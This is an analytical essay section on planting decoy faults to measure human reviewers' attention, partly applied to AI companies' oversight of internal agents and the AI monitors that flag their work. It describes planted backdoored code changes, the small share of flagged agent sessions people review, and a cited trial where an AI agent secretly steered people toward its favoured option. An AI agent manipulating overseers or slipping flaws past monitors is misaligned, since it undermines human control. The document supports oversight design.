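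A few decoys a month can measure attention, but they probably won't change a reviewer's expectations much. In Becker's first experiment, one image in six was a decoy. At that rate, a developer who answers 50 permission prompts in an afternoon would have to answer ten more. Raising the share of faulty items from 1% to 50% would take about 980 decoys for every 1,000 real items. If a company does use enough decoys to change a reviewer's expectations, her score will describe how she reviews while the decoys keep coming. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

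### What a score of 40 out of 50 means

Companies that pay large numbers of people for small online tasks, such as labelling photographs, have long used a check similar to decoys. They mix in gold questions, which are items with known answers, and drop workers who get too many wrong. This works quite well for labelling because a correct label on any photograph is evidence that the worker looked at it. Decoys at a review gate must contain deliberate faults, because the right answer for real items is nearly always "approve" and a reviewer who approved everything unread would do well on gold questions drawn from them at random.

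A labelling company can also ask hundreds of gold questions and replace a worker the same day. An employer can test a reviewer far fewer times, so luck has a large effect on the reviewer's score.

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 decoys, her measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Even if she catches all 50, her true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the same arithmetic as for a run of error-free briefs. At one decoy a week, it takes almost a year to test her on 50.

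Changes in her catch rate are harder to detect. If she catches 30 of the next 50 decoys, the drop from 80% to 60% is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. If she catches 35, the drop could easily be luck. Measuring her catch rate to within five percentage points would take nearly 250 decoys. The employer could reach 50 in five weeks by pooling the results of ten reviewers, but it would learn only the team's overall catch rate.

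Sound items matter as much as faulty ones for measuring sensitivity. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 of each, the d′ of a reviewer who catches half of all faults has a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of sound items to 400 lowers it to 0.16. Sound items are easy to find because the queue is full of them, but somebody has to confirm that they are sound.

A company could also use decoy results to check its other signals. If the reviewers who spend very little time on an item are also the ones who approve decoys, its review-time flags provide some evidence of inattention.

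### Testing the people behind AI monitors

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, throughout the work of their internal agents. The companies would report to governments the share that got past both the human reviewers and the AI monitors, which are models that watch other AI agents for bad behaviour. Pistillo, Mengesha and their colleagues work at Apollo Research, which already runs such tests on companies' monitors, but they know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

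They also say that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The figure rests on two companies' voluntary reports. OpenAI's implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions went to a person. For Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues combine three numbers. Its monitors flag about 100,000 session records a week, these are one or two in every 1,000, and people review about 50. The total must then be between 50 million and 100 million a week, so people review

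50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005% to 50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

The arithmetic is right, but the Anthropic numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. The figure also leaves out the engineers who read an agent's code in their ordinary work. The paper's opening summary describes it as the share of activity that people review at all, which is broader than the evidence supports. A small share isn't alarming in itself, because the monitors exist to pick out what people should see. I find it more worrying that people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them.

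This also creates a problem for the proposed measure. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and its monitors miss 100. If the safety reviewers look only at flagged work, they will never see those 100, and the company will report a miss rate of at least 10% however good its reviewers are. A flaw that a monitor flags and a reviewer then dismisses would seem to count as identified, although nobody has stopped it. To measure how well the reviewers perform, the company would have to put decoys directly into their queue and report the results for people and monitors separately.

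Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies keep certain decisions for people, such as whether to release a model, and occasionally give those people a flawed proposal from an AI agent to see whether they override it. They cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time, but don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway.

Gan and Gan warn that a good automated check can hide a decline in the skill of the people behind it. In their simulation, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it stops paying for practice. When the checker fails, its staff detect only 21.5%. An organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75% when it fails. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they show why a company should run some decoys with the automated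 check switched off.

Comparing the results can also reveal automation bias. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 50% of planted faults and the checker alone catches 80%, both with a 5% false alarm rate. If they detect different things and she uses both sources fully, they should catch about 91% together, according to Gan and Gan's formula. If they catch only 80% together, she is adding nothing, either because she accepts all the checker's verdicts or because she and the checker miss the same faults.

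Gan and Gan want organisations to repeat such tests over months or years, because one test is too imprecise to detect a gradual loss of skill. They also propose an experiment, which nobody has run yet, in which teams receive an AI checker in random order and researchers regularly test them without it. A separate, randomly chosen group would get extra training to see whether that prevents the decline.

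### Faults that nobody planted

Decoys measure only whether reviewers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. For example, a contract reviewer could catch every decoy with a wrong notice period and still overlook a missing liability clause.

The letter experiments suggest that decoys, if they help at all, help reviewers find only the kinds of fault the decoys contain. Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O. When every decoy contained one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at shapes that resembled the more common decoy. They didn't become detectably worse at finding the letter that never appeared in a decoy, but a reviewer with a fixed amount of time might miss more unfamiliar faults if she spends more of that time looking for familiar ones.

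A company can widen the range of faults its decoys cover by basing some on faults that people discovered after approval, asking outsiders to invent others, and changing the mix often. Becker and colleagues think that varied decoys from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people spot other items in that category, though they haven't tested this. None of these methods produces a decoy for a fault that nobody has imagined, so the company still has to look for such faults by re-examining a random sample of what its reviewers approved.

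### When reviewers can tell

Reviewers may also learn to recognise decoys. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 fictional-weapon images from their own airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

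Recognisable decoys inflate the hit rate. If the screeners had caught all of the recognisable 34%, their overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also see a risk to security, because screeners might start looking for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

In a review queue, the equivalent might be an unfamiliar author or a project that nobody is working on. Copying real items makes decoys harder to recognize, and so does using each decoy only once, since colleagues talk. The company can also test its decoys beforehand by correcting their planted faults, mixing 50 of them with 50 real items, and asking an experienced reviewer to sort them. She would get about half right by guessing, so if she gets 70 right, something other than the faults is revealing the decoys.

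Even a perfect decoy probably overstates reviewers' everyday performance somewhat, because people who suspect a test behave differently, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less if the company never stops using decoys, since reviewers then always have reason to suspect one.

### The cost in attention and trust

Decoys use up some of the attention they are supposed to protect. Reviewing fifty decoy prompts at ten seconds each takes about eight minutes, but reviewing fifty decoy documents at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, delaying real work. Decoys can also slow down review of the other items. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent when there were many decoys, compared with 13.5 seconds without them, though some of that extra time may have been useful searching.

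So decoys suit short, frequent items best. For long documents, the company might plant a few decoys each year and pool the results across a team.

The damage to trust is harder to estimate. A reviewer who discovers that her employer has been secretly trying to trick her has reason to resent it, and she may start rejecting doubtful items to protect her score. Telling reviewers about the programme in advance removes the deception and doesn't seem to spoil the effect. Chen and Howe told participants exactly why the extra images were there, and they still became more willing to report a target.

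How employers respond to a miss probably matters more. Airports give more training to screeners who miss too many decoys, though a screener who has to stop work until she passes a test may well see that as punishment. An employer who disciplines people over scores based on only a handful of decoys each will often be punishing them for bad luck.

Reviewers might also get used to decoys and assume that a real attack is another decoy. They would still refuse it, but they might not warn anybody. The simplest answer is to treat every item caught as real until the system identifies it as a decoy.

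### Attackers who choose the fault

A test designer spreads decoys over many kinds of fault, but an attacker who knows a reviewer's weakness will use the kind she misses most. Suppose she catches 87% of the faults in each of nine kinds and 20% in a tenth. Her average is about 80%, but she will miss four out of five attacks of the tenth kind. Her lowest score is more informative than her average, but it is also the least certain. If 50 decoys are spread evenly over ten kinds, there are only five of each, and catching one of five is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%.

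An attacker who buries a payload chooses the surrounding material as well as the fault. Catching a decoy in a five-page document is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would catch the same fault in a 90-page one.

The best reply is to have skilled people play the attacker. They would know how the gate works, choose the fault and the item themselves, and change their approach after each failure. The same barriers would keep anything they submit from taking effect. Gan and Gan note that researchers who test safeguards against misbehaving AI agents already create such attacks, which could serve as decoys for human reviewers. This kind of test is expensive, and it measures reviewers only against these particular attackers. A real attacker might be more skilled, make more attempts, or wait until an automated check is not working.

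A poor decoy score is therefore more informative than a good one. Reviewers who miss half of the ordinary faults their employer planted are unlikely to do better against someone who is trying to get past them. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted faults, the employer has ruled out simple inattention to those faults but still needs fixed limits on the most damaging actions.
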